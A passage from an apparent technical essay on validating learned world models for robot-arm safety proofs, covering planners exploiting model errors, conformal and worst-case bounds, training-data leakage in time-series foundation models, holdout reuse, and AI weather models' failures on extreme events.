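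This repair doesn't work for the very high targets that a safety proof needs. A 99.9% target allows only 0.1% error, so making up for a 1% loss would require raising the target above 100%, which is impossible.

### Support, this time in the validation data

Weighting works only if every situation and action that can occur in deployment has a non-zero probability in validation. If the testers never make a certain kind of push, they have no measured error for it to reweight. This is again a support requirement, but on the validation data instead of the network's training corpus.

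This is an improvement because the testers own the validation data and can examine them. Unlike internet video, the data also include the action and measured outcome for every push. If the planner prefers pushes that are rare in the data, testers can record more of them or forbid the planner to use them. They can also choose the validation pushes at random from everything the planner is allowed to do, so every allowed push has a chance of being included. They have less control over the situations, since nobody can list in advance every object that people will leave on the table.

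A planner that always picks the best push from a continuous range still violates the condition, because the chance that a random validation push matches it exactly is zero. Choosing from a fixed set of pushes avoids this, as does adding random variation to the planner's choice.

As with training support, non-zero probability alone is a weak condition, because the weights can still be large. If no weight exceeds B, the error rate in deployment is at most B times the rate in validation. Suppose testers pick each validation push uniformly from a menu of 100. Then any planner using the menu has an action ratio of at most 100, and if the situations are distributed as in validation, B is 100. After 3,000 validation pushes without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% in validation but 10% for whatever planner the arm uses later. Lowering the planner's bound to 0.1% would take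 about 300,000 pushes without an error. A planner's earlier pushes also affect the situations it meets later, which can raise B further.

Validation therefore replaces the unknown support of the training data with one that testers can inspect and extend, but it requires them to collect enough data. The bound of B times the validation error rate is less pessimistic than it may look. It allows for a planner that picks exactly the pushes the network gets wrong, and optimisation tends to do something close to this.

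### How a search selects errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The plan with the highest estimate is simply the one with the largest positive error. The approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* for the expected maximum of n normal draws is

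(0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴,

which gives 3.24 for n = 1,000. The model is right on average about each plan, yet it overestimates the chosen plan by more than three standard deviations. With a million plans the figure is about 4.9.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced this effect to decision analysis. In its example of three equal options, the expected overestimate is 0.85. Equal options are the extreme case, and a 2007 correction to the paper's simulation results confirms that the expected overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. Similar plans also tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 neighbouring pushes have the same effect as a smaller number of independent ones.

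The arm's safety check can select errors even if the planner doesn't try to maximise the mug's distance from the edge. Suppose all 1,000 candidate pushes would send the mug to the floor, and the network has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly predicting a safe landing for each. The chance that at least one push passes the check is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Since only wrong predictions pass, the planner then executes a push that breaks the mug.

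*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about world-model planners for driving. First, even if the model is unbiased for every fixed candidate plan, the planner overestimates the value of the plan it chooses, on average by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best one. Second, that loss is never more than the sum of the model's absolute errors on the chosen plan and the best plan. Accurate predictions for the other plans therefore don't help if the model is badly wrong about the one the planner chooses.

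Reinforcement learning researchers call the general problem model exploitation. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) gives an example from a simulated task of catching a ball in a cup. The planner often chose actions to move the ball through the bottom of the cup, because errors in the learned model near contact made this look possible.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when their true order is the reverse. It proves that, on sufficiently rich sets of policies, any model that orders policies differently from reality is exploitable, except in trivial cases where every policy has the same value. This shows only that a misranked pair exists, and the misranking may be tiny, so the paper also bounds its size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at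 most 0.1% in total variation, policies can't be misranked by more than about 0.1 over an effective horizon of 10 steps (1% of the highest possible return), or about 10 over 100 steps (10%).

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how much more a planner exploits its reward model as it searches harder. Their simulated robots planned with reward models learned from preference labels. On a drawer-opening task, a reward model trained on human labels agreed with 97% of held-out labels. A policy that imitated demonstrations opened the drawer in all 10 runs. But a planner that started from this policy and searched hard for high predicted reward opened it in none of 20, and its true return was 76% lower. Another reward model had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its correlation with the true return was only 0.07 on the plans the planner was comparing.

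These failures came from learned rewards. When Bakshi and Bose combined a learned dynamics model with the true reward, hard search still improved on the imitating policy in both tasks they tested. Other recent work also found little exploitation of learned dynamics. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated swing-up task, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all its planners were too optimistic by nearly the same amount, and found no evidence that the gradient-based method exploited the model more than random sampling did. Testers therefore have to measure how much a given planner exploits its model.

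### Testing the planner and the network together

The most direct solution is to freeze the planner, run it, and measure the network's errors on the pushes the planner chooses. These errors come from the deployment distribution and include the effects of search. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) relies on the same separation in policy learning, where the outcomes used to evaluate a policy are not used to choose it.

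Fixing the tolerance in advance also solves the chicken-and-egg problem. Testers set δ to 2 centimetres, build the planner with that margin, and then run it for 3,000 independent pushes. If no error exceeds 2 centimetres, the 0.1% bound applies to this planner. If the test fails and engineers change the planner, testers need fresh pushes and should count the attempts. To keep 95% confidence over five attempts, they can use a 99% bound for each, which takes about 4,600 pushes with no error above 2 centimetres. One drawback is that an unproven planner has to push real objects, so testers may have to start with ones that don't break.

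If δ comes from the errors themselves, testers can iterate. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues begin with a margin wide enough to be safe for the first plan. After each round, they recalibrate the margin using the observed results, then add an allowance for how much the next plan could change the environment's behaviour. This allowance is a sensitivity constant multiplied by the largest change in the control inputs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar allowance, because a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next.

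The allowance provides a guarantee in every round. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an earlier iterative method guarantees only that the process settles down under certain conditions, not that coverage holds after each update. But the sensitivity constant is an assumption about the environment. It may be reasonable for a quadcopter, one of the two systems on which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested their method in simulation. For a glass that slides under one push and tips over under a slightly harder one, the constant may have to be so large that the planner can hardly move.

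Engineers can also retrain the model where the planner exploited it, as *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planner's own trajectories, which raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. If a component of the world model is frozen, engineers can retrain only the parts around it, and testers must then validate the model again.

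### Penalising uncertainty

Many planners subtract a penalty from a plan's score when the model's predictions seem uncertain. A common measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among several trained models. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning from fixed datasets, describes uncertainty estimation as the main defence in earlier work against exploitation of the model.

Disagreement between models misses the errors they all share. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement underestimated the spread of the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because all their reward models had learned from the same labels. A penalty based on disagreement restored the drawer task to 10 successes out of 10 with synthetic labels, but only 1 out of 10 with human labels. World models built around one large pretrained network are especially prone to shared errors, because several trained versions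 of the added layers all use the same frozen network and so share its mistakes.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked errors well only near the training support. When a pretrained component's training data are unknown, outside evaluators can't tell where that support lies. A penalty on disagreement may still keep a planner away from many bad plans, but the error bound used in the proof has to come from testing the planner with the penalty switched on.

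### Planning for the worst nearby distribution

Testers who can't describe the deployment distribution can instead assume that it lies within some distance of the validation data and prepare for the worst case. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, developed a version of conformal prediction that does this. For one measure of distance, the chi-square divergence, the calculation is short. Let D be the average of (w − 1)² over the validation distribution. If a prediction set has coverage β in validation, its coverage under any distribution within distance D is at least

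β − √(D·β·(1 − β)).

For the strongest shift in Mittal and Gupta's experiment, D is about 6, so a set's coverage could fall from 90% to below 20% in the worst case. They measured 55% coverage because their shift was not the worst one of that size.

Small error rates are sensitive to the distance. If D is 0.01, meaning that the weights typically differ from one by about 10%, an error rate of 0.1% can rise to 0.42%. To guarantee 0.1% despite this, testers would have to establish a rate of about 0.008% on the validation distribution, which takes around 36,000 error-free pushes instead of 3,000.

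Strong optimisation moves much further than this. Always taking the top-scored of 1,000 candidates, instead of a random one, can give a D of 999, and the formula then gives no useful guarantee. Bakshi and Bose use the same mathematics to limit the planner. They prove that the gain a planner predicts from its search can differ from the true gain by at most the spread of the scoring errors across the candidates, multiplied by √D. Their planner shifts weight towards high-scoring candidates only as far as this bound justifies. They estimated the spread by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates by true return. On the drawer task and one other, this planner succeeded in every run and kept 86–94% of the imitating policy's return. When one author ranked the pairs instead, for a reward model trained on that author's own labels, the rankings shared the reward model's mistakes and the drawer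 opened in only 5 of 10 runs.

Testers can combine the worst-case approach with weighting. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in the inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on them, which gives smaller prediction sets than a single worst-case allowance for both. For the arm, weights could correct for the planner's preference for long pushes, and a worst-case allowance could cover a table with slightly different friction. Testers still have to assume how large that allowance should be. Cauchois and colleagues propose ways to estimate a plausible shift from variation within the data, but testers can't tell from one table's data how different the next table will be.

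## Whether held-out data are new to a pretrained model

Every bound so far assumes that the network never trained on the validation data. Engineers who train their own network can ensure this by setting some recordings aside before training starts. But the developer of a pretrained network chose its training data before the testers were involved. If the testers take their validation pushes from a public collection of robot recordings, the network may have trained on the same files, and nobody outside the developer can check.

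An unknown corpus therefore undermines the test as well as the support-based guarantee. Suppose the network has memorised every push in its training data and predicts each one to within 2 centimetres. If 90% of the 3,000 validation pushes were in the corpus, only the other 300 can reveal an error. A test without failures then bounds the error rate at 1%, rather than the 0.1% that the testers would report. They can't correct the figure without knowing how many of the pushes were in the corpus.

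### Leakage and familiarity

Direct leakage means that the pretraining corpus contains the test recordings themselves. Indirect leakage means that it contains closely related recordings, such as video of the same pushes from a second camera. Familiarity with a domain is broader than leakage. A network trained on thousands of videos of sliding mugs will probably predict new mugs well, even if none of those videos is related to the test recordings. Its low errors on mugs are real, but they are weak evidence about its errors on surgical instruments.

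Researchers have measured these effects most thoroughly in time-series foundation models. These networks train on large collections of numerical records, such as electricity demand or daily rainfall, and forecast new series without further training. Their developers draw on the same public archives as benchmark designers. *Chronos* (2024), which introduced one such model, notes that training on more datasets therefore leaves fewer for testing.

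Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through 22 published models. Only 6% of the datasets, about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any model. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on records of Australian electricity demand that were used to test Chronos and Google's TimesFM. Comparing dataset names is not a reliable way to find such overlaps. One archive contains part of the Australian data a second time under another name, with every value divided by 1,000. Two other datasets share a name and cite the same source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides.

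### How much leakage improves the scores

Meyer and colleagues also collected cases in which leakage seems to have improved a model's score. They define the improvements in several ways, so the last column of the table gives each one as a share of the error without leakage.

| Test | Seen in training | Reported improvement | Share of the error without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published benchmark | Three of the test datasets | 47–184% | 32–65% |
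| Moirai, forecasting at short, medium and long range | Data from the benchmark | 8, 15 and 29 percentage points | 9%, 20% and 23% |
| Madrid metro ridership | Bus, road and train ridership from the test period | 43% | 43% |
| The S&P 500 in the crash of 2020 | Seven other stock indices from the test period | 11.6% | 12.3% |

An error can't fall by more than 100%, so the 184% in the first row is presumably a percentage of the leaked model's smaller error. The Moirai figures are differences between percentage errors, which averaged between 74% and 125% without leakage. For the S&P 500, Meyer and colleagues averaged the percentage improvements from ten runs, while the last column compares the average errors.

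All four cases have weaknesses as measurements of leakage. The first compares different models, so part of the gap may be due to skill, although the best pretrained model led by at most 14% on the datasets that had not leaked. The Moirai case compares two versions of the model trained on different corpora. Six of its 36 pairs of scores also appear twice, under different datasets, apparently by mistake. In the Madrid experiment, almost all the training series closely followed the metro. The stock-market experiment is more realistic, because the seven indices supplied less than 1% of the training observations. The network trained on the crash in other countries did better in eight of ten runs, and its advantage disappeared after the crash. But Meyer and colleagues trained a small network for the experiment, and a released model might behave differently.

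### Rain gauges with a known history

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured direct leakage in released models whose training files they could inspect. The Chronos corpus includes daily rainfall from one group of American gauges but not from other gauges in the same network. They compared 300 stretches of 576 days from the first group with the training files, value by value, and all but one matched exactly. They then compared the models' forecasts for gauges in the corpus with forecasts for gauges outside it, over the same years. Half of the outside gauges were within 39 kilometres of one in the corpus.

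The models did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on, with a loss 3–4% higher, though this difference could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues therefore calculated the largest advantage from training that the data would still allow. After they adjusted for how hard each stretch was to forecast, this limit was 4.8–5.2% of the average loss, depending on model size, with 97.5% confidence. It rose to 5.2–5.7% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. They ran a separate check with five models whose published corpora don't list these gauges. Those models also did worse on the gauges the original models had trained on, and the comparison gave a limit of 5.8%.

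A 5% advantage would mean that the model assigns about 10% more probability to the rainfall that occurred. The limit is this low partly because the observed difference was in the opposite direction, since the study could reliably have detected only a true advantage of 11.5% or more. The limit also applies only to average loss, so it doesn't restrict how often memorising a case turns a large error into a small one. A test with a 2-centimetre tolerance counts those changes.

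To find out when leakage would matter, Yang and colleagues planted copies of rainfall records in a small training set and continued training six models on it. Five of the six forecast exact copies noticeably better after training on them 8 to 80 times. The sixth, a small version of Moirai, showed no effect even after 320 exposures. They estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of a gauge's record about once in unmixed form and almost never included an exact copy of a whole 576-day stretch. Memorisation in ordinary pretraining probably takes more exposures than in this experiment, because the planted copies made up 19% of the small training set and the models trained on them last.

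Training on related data had weaker effects in most of the models. The exception was TimesFM, which improved clearly on records after training only on near-copies of them or on blends of them with other records. Indirect leakage can therefore matter for one model family even if it hardly affects another.

### Detecting training data from outside

Membership detection means inferring from a model's behaviour whether particular data were in its training corpus. The simplest approach is to look for unusually low loss. Yang and colleagues tried four scores based on loss, and none could distinguish the gauges in the Chronos corpus, which the model had seen about once, from other gauges. The same scores separated planted copies from unseen records almost perfectly after 320 exposures.

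Low loss is also ambiguous, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that has never seen it. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes a model briefly on the suspect dataset and checks whether loss falls rapidly with little change to the weights, compared with reference models that have no time-series pretraining. Across six models and 137 datasets, its best version had a balanced accuracy of 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, which came from documentation. The method uses a strict threshold to avoid false positives, and if it rarely flags clean datasets, a balanced accuracy of 60% means that it detects only about a fifth of contaminated ones.

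A negative result from such a detector is therefore poor evidence that test data are new. The fine-tuning method also requires access to the weights, which testers don't have if the network runs only on its developer's servers.

### Testing on later data

A network can't have trained on data recorded after its release. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, used this to compare six pretrained models with seven other forecasting methods on seven groups of series from 1 January 2026 onwards. Pretrained models ranked first in five groups: daily, weekly and monthly Wikipedia pageviews, hourly weather and hourly air quality. Theta, a simple statistical method, ranked first on Danish electricity data, though several pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from the rest.

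Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that all six models predate the test data. This is wrong for TimesFM-3, which came out on 31 August 2026, when the test period was almost over (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*). Google Research's model card, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, gives November 2023 as the cutoff for Wikipedia data, so the test pageviews were probably new to the model. However, the evidence for this is the developer's own statement, and *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) took its details of the model from Google's blog post, model card and configuration file. The wrong release date matters little to the overall result, because TimesFM-2.5, released in September 2025, had nearly the same scores.

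The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia pageviews, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Some of this gain came from comparing only with classical methods, since a small neural network trained on the same series also beat them. Compared with the best of the seven other methods, the gains from pretraining were 11–21% on the three Wikipedia groups and below 5% on weather and air quality.

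Wikipedia pageviews also made up most of the training data for the first version of TimesFM, at roughly 300 billion data points (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023, *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*). To check whether this exposure explains the gains, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the pretrained models against one another on the same series, so that the difficulty of the series cancels out. On average, TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of Chronos models on Wikipedia but only 0.09 places ahead elsewhere.

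The effect is modest. For a randomly chosen pair of one Wikipedia series and one other series, TimesFM has the larger lead on the Wikipedia series about 56% of the time. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists 100,000 daily Wikipedia series in Chronos's original corpus, about a thousandth as much Wikipedia data as TimesFM was trained on. The comparison is therefore between models with more and less familiarity with Wikipedia data, and the two families differ in other ways that could affect the ranking. Still, familiarity is a plausible explanation for where pretraining helped most, which seasonality and noise did not explain.

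### How the three studies fit together

The studies seem to disagree about how much earlier exposure matters because they make different comparisons. In the rain-gauge study, both groups of gauges recorded American weather in the same years, often from the same storms, so comparing them removes most of the effect of related data and general familiarity. The study found that training on the exact records added little. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used later data that models released before 2026 could not have memorised, though familiarity with the domain could still help those models. The largest improvements that Meyer and colleagues report come from comparisons that mix several of these effects with other differences between models.

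The Moirai results are the hardest to reconcile. The version with leaked data had much lower errors, yet the planted copies had no effect on the Moirai model that Yang and colleagues tested. One reason may be model size, since they planted copies only in a small version, whose advantage in the leakage comparison was only 4 percentage points, against 34 for the large version. Another may be the kind of leakage. Yang and colleagues describe the leaked data as the benchmark's training splits, which are separate from the values that the model has to forecast. If so, the leaked version was trained on the benchmark's datasets but not necessarily on the values used to test it, which is closer to familiarity than to memorisation.

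The effects of direct leakage are not always small. Yang and colleagues cite experiments with language models in which a single copy of a test set in the training data measurably lowered the loss on that test. They conclude that an audit of one model does not transfer to another.

### From time series to video and robots

The distinction between leakage and familiarity applies equally to video and robot models, but the measured figures probably don't. The largest Chronos model in the rain-gauge study has 709 million parameters, while the video generator inside Dianjing has 33 billion. The larger of the two Chronos models trained with planted data memorised a record after fewer exposures, so a much larger network might need fewer still. The number of exposures is also unknown for most video models. Popular clips can appear online many times, though some developers remove near-duplicates, as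 Google did for Veo.

Checking a video corpus would be harder than checking the rainfall data, even with full access. Cropping or compressing a clip changes almost every pixel value, so the exact matching that worked for rainfall would miss many copies. The absence of robot actions from internet video helps little, because a network that has memorised a clip of a push could reproduce the ending from the opening frames without having learned how the push caused it. Indirect leakage is also plausible if many public robot recordings come from the same few laboratories, with the same tables and cameras.

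### What new recordings fix

The arm's testers can avoid direct leakage by keeping a fixed copy of the network and testing it on pushes they record after its release. The corpus then can't contain other recordings of the same pushes either. If the world model's builders trained additional layers themselves, they must also keep the new pushes out of that training.

Comparing scores on old and new recordings is a poor way to measure how much leakage inflated the old scores. Yang and colleagues also collected rainfall records from June 2024 onwards, after the release of the Chronos models, and found that they were easier to forecast than the older records. The difference was about twice the gap between gauges inside and outside the corpus. A simple statistic of the rainfall, calculated without any model, could also distinguish the two periods. Similarly, a change in the arm's error rate between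 old and new pushes could come from different lighting or a more worn table.

Testing on new recordings doesn't remove the network's familiarity with the domain, but the safety proof doesn't require that. If the arm will push ordinary mugs, the network's experience with mugs helps it equally in the test and in use, so a bound from new, representative pushes is valid. The bound is unreliable for other objects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results show how large the difference can be for TimesFM-2.5, whose forecast ranges should contain the true value 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 82% of the time for daily Wikipedia pageviews but only 65% of the time for Danish electricity. Familiarity is not the only cause, since the figure for monthly Wikipedia pageviews was 70%. A test on the daily pageviews alone would not have revealed either shortfall.

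Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend holding out whole domains as well as later dates. Testers can't hold out a domain without knowing which domains are in the corpus, so they can't do this when the developer keeps the corpus secret. They can instead collect data in every domain where they intend to use the arm. But even a large sample from the right domain may miss the rare extremes on which a network does worst.

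### Using one test set many times

New recordings also lose their value if engineers use them repeatedly to choose between models or settings. Suppose engineers try 100 configurations of the arm's network on the same 3,000 pushes, and each configuration has a true error rate of 0.2%. A single configuration has a 0.25% chance of passing the test without a failure. If failures are independent between configurations, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. The testers would then report a bound of 0.1% for a network with a true error rate of 0.2%.

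Testers can divide the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound by the number of attempts, as they can for repeated tests of a planner. If the engineers choose all 100 configurations before the test, the number of error-free pushes required rises from 3,000 to only about 7,600. The same correction works if they design each configuration after the previous one fails, as long as they stop at the first success and learn nothing from the test except that the last attempt failed. Because they get the same message after every failure, they can't use it to tailor the network to the particular pushes in the test set. If they can see which pushes failed, they can adjust the network to those pushes, which invalidates the correction.

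*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) studies the general problem of choosing each question about a dataset based on earlier answers. It draws on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single data point can influence an output. If no single data point affects the answers much, engineers can't easily fit their network to the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) uses this idea to build a reusable holdout.

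Engineers can inspect one data set freely but can query a second only through an algorithm. When they ask for an average, such as the share of pushes with an error above 2 centimetres, the algorithm computes it on both sets. If the two values roughly agree, it returns the one from the first set, which reveals very little about the second. If they differ, it returns the value from the second set with random noise added, and this uses up one of a limited number of corrections. The algorithm also adds noise to the comparison.

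Let m be the number of questions, B the budget of corrections, τ the largest acceptable error in an answer and β the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the guarded set needs about

n ≈ √B · ln(m/β) / τ²

data points. Additional questions cost little, because m appears only inside a logarithm, but precision is expensive. For 100 questions, a budget of ten corrections and a β of 5%, the formula gives about 240,000 pushes for answers accurate to one percentage point. Accuracy to a tenth of a point takes about 24 million. The omitted constants make these only rough figures, but the method is clearly ill-suited to establishing error rates as low as 0.1%. It would be far cheaper for the arm's engineers to use one set of pushes as often as they like during development and then record 3,000 new ones for a single final test.

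## Experiments in which good average accuracy hid large errors

A final test on 3,000 new pushes still measures only average error, and a network can have a low average while failing on one kind of push. When the corpus is secret, testers can't easily find out which kind that might be. Weather forecasting is a good place to study this problem because most AI weather models learn from the same public dataset, ERA5, which reconstructs past global weather from observations and a physics-based model. Researchers can therefore compare how a model performs on an ordinary held-out test with how it performs in conditions absent from its training data. The models predict the atmosphere several hours ahead from its current state, so they resemble world models without actions.

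### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 versions of the weather model FourCastNet, five on each of five training sets made from ERA5 data for 1979–2015. The five versions trained on each set started from different random weights. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm intensifies. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and they counted storms below 970 hPa as Category 5, the strongest class.

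| Training set | Samples removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A random 25%, none with a strong cyclone | As good as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | The 25% with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | Far too weak |
| No strong West Pacific cyclones | Those with such a pressure in the tropical West Pacific | In that ocean, worse than with the full set but much better than with no strong cyclones |
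| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Those with such a pressure in the tropical North Atlantic | The same pattern in the North Atlantic |

The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For each storm, Sun and colleagues ran the five versions from 51 slightly different starting states, which gives 5,100 forecasts per training set for each starting time.

The models trained without strong cyclones would have passed an ordinary test. Their scores for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones were similar to those of the models trained on everything, and they predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well. But they could not predict how strong those storms would become. In forecasts that began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the storm strengthened for about a day, then slowed sharply and barely got below 980 hPa. In forecasts that began a day after the crossing,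 the storm weakened. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The models trained with data removed at random did as well as those trained on everything, so having less data does not explain the failure.

The forecasts also gave no sign that they were wrong. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full and randomly reduced datasets reached Category 5. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa for five days, which would mean a moderate Category 3 storm. Five separately trained versions made this same error, so disagreement between models would have been a poor way to detect it.

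Checking physical consistency would not have helped much either. In a real cyclone, wind and pressure approximately balance above the lowest layer of air. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from the full models broke this balance about as badly as those from the models trained without strong cyclones.

Average scores miss such failures because cyclones are small and rare. They occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026).

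### What counts as being inside the training data

Two further results from Sun and colleagues show how hard it is to define the training support, even with the whole dataset available.

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so the pressure of a Category 5 cyclone was within the range of the training data. But these mid-latitude storms did not help with Category 5 cyclones, probably because they work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from rising moist air and have their strongest winds near the centre, whereas mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts across the atmosphere and often have only light winds where the pressure is very low.

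Models trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean, either the Atlantic or the West Pacific, gave the opposite result. They predicted that every tested storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. Yet if location counts as part of the situation, these storms were outside the support of the training data. For 3 of the 13 West Pacific storms, the models trained without that ocean's strong cyclones did about as well as the models trained on all the data.

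Testers who trusted the network within the range of pressures in its training data would therefore have accepted forecasts that failed badly. If they had also required the training data to include a strong cyclone in the same ocean, they would have rejected forecasts with some skill. The network's skill seems to depend on whether the training data contain storms that work in the same way as the one being forecast, but judging this takes a good understanding of storms. The arm's testers would need a similar understanding of every object on the table, and they would still need the training data.

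A random split between training and test data doesn't reveal the problem because both sets can contain similarly extreme storms, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out.

Sun and colleagues tested one model on one type of weather. They chose FourCastNet partly because newer models take much more compute to train. They expect the failure to extend to other models that learn in the same way, but call the wider implications speculative.

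### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Unprecedented weather also occurs without anyone editing the data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues collected cases from 2020 in which a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands.

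One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the previous record.

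The heat records make up about 0.09% of the 179 million combinations of place and time in the test, so a network that failed on every record could still meet an error bound of 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data. But selecting cases by their outcome can produce the same pattern without any such problem. Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed, with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The single forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 38 °C. If the record is 40 °C, this forecast is on average 2.4 °C too low on days that break the record, 3.3 °C too low on days that break it by more than 1 °C, and 4.2 °C too low on days that break it by more than 2 °C.

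Scoring only the observed records also favours a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms don't count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it and also reported errors over all the data. They then compared how many predicted records occurred and how many actual records each model predicted, and HRES again did better. HRES also had smaller errors than the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, a selection that depends on the forecasts instead of the outcome.

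These checks address false alarms, but the models also differ in what they predict. An AI model trained to minimise squared error predicts an average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one of them. If a safety proof uses the forecast as a single number, a record forecast 3 °C too mild is a 3 °C error whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy, because a model that predicts averages could do much better if it gave a range of outcomes.

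### Newer models that predict a range of outcomes

Many newer weather models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts whose spread expresses uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records, since they are trained on the same historical data. But two studies from October 2026 found that AI ensembles forecast record heat better than the leading physics-based ensemble.

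*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with a physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, the two models' predicted probabilities of a heat record had Brier scores (mean squared errors) 21% and 24% better than the physics ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles.

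In the comparison with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models still did better, but 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of their ensembles. A prediction set that covered the whole range of either AI ensemble would therefore have missed about half of these records. Some of the misses may reflect differences between a station and the average over its grid cell, and selecting cases because they turned out to be records raises the share of misses for any forecaster.

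*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble, using a score that counts only the part of each forecast beyond the local record. All four did better on heat and cold at every lead time tested. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse than the physics ensemble two days ahead.

Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for record heat was 21% better than the physics ensemble's. About 99% of this improvement came from cases in which no record occurred, because WeatherNext 2 had assigned less probability to records that didn't happen. On the heat records that did happen, its full forecast distribution scored 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. The 21% improvement is useful for avoiding false alarms, but it is weak evidence of how the model performs when a record is broken. The result was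 different for cold that broke the record by a wide margin, where all four AI ensembles forecast the events better than the physics ensemble did.

The choice of reference data also matters. In Wessel and colleagues' test, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the analysis that HRES starts from contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For temperature, the AI models had smaller errors on records when ERA5 was the reference, while HRES had smaller errors when its own analysis was the reference. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference.

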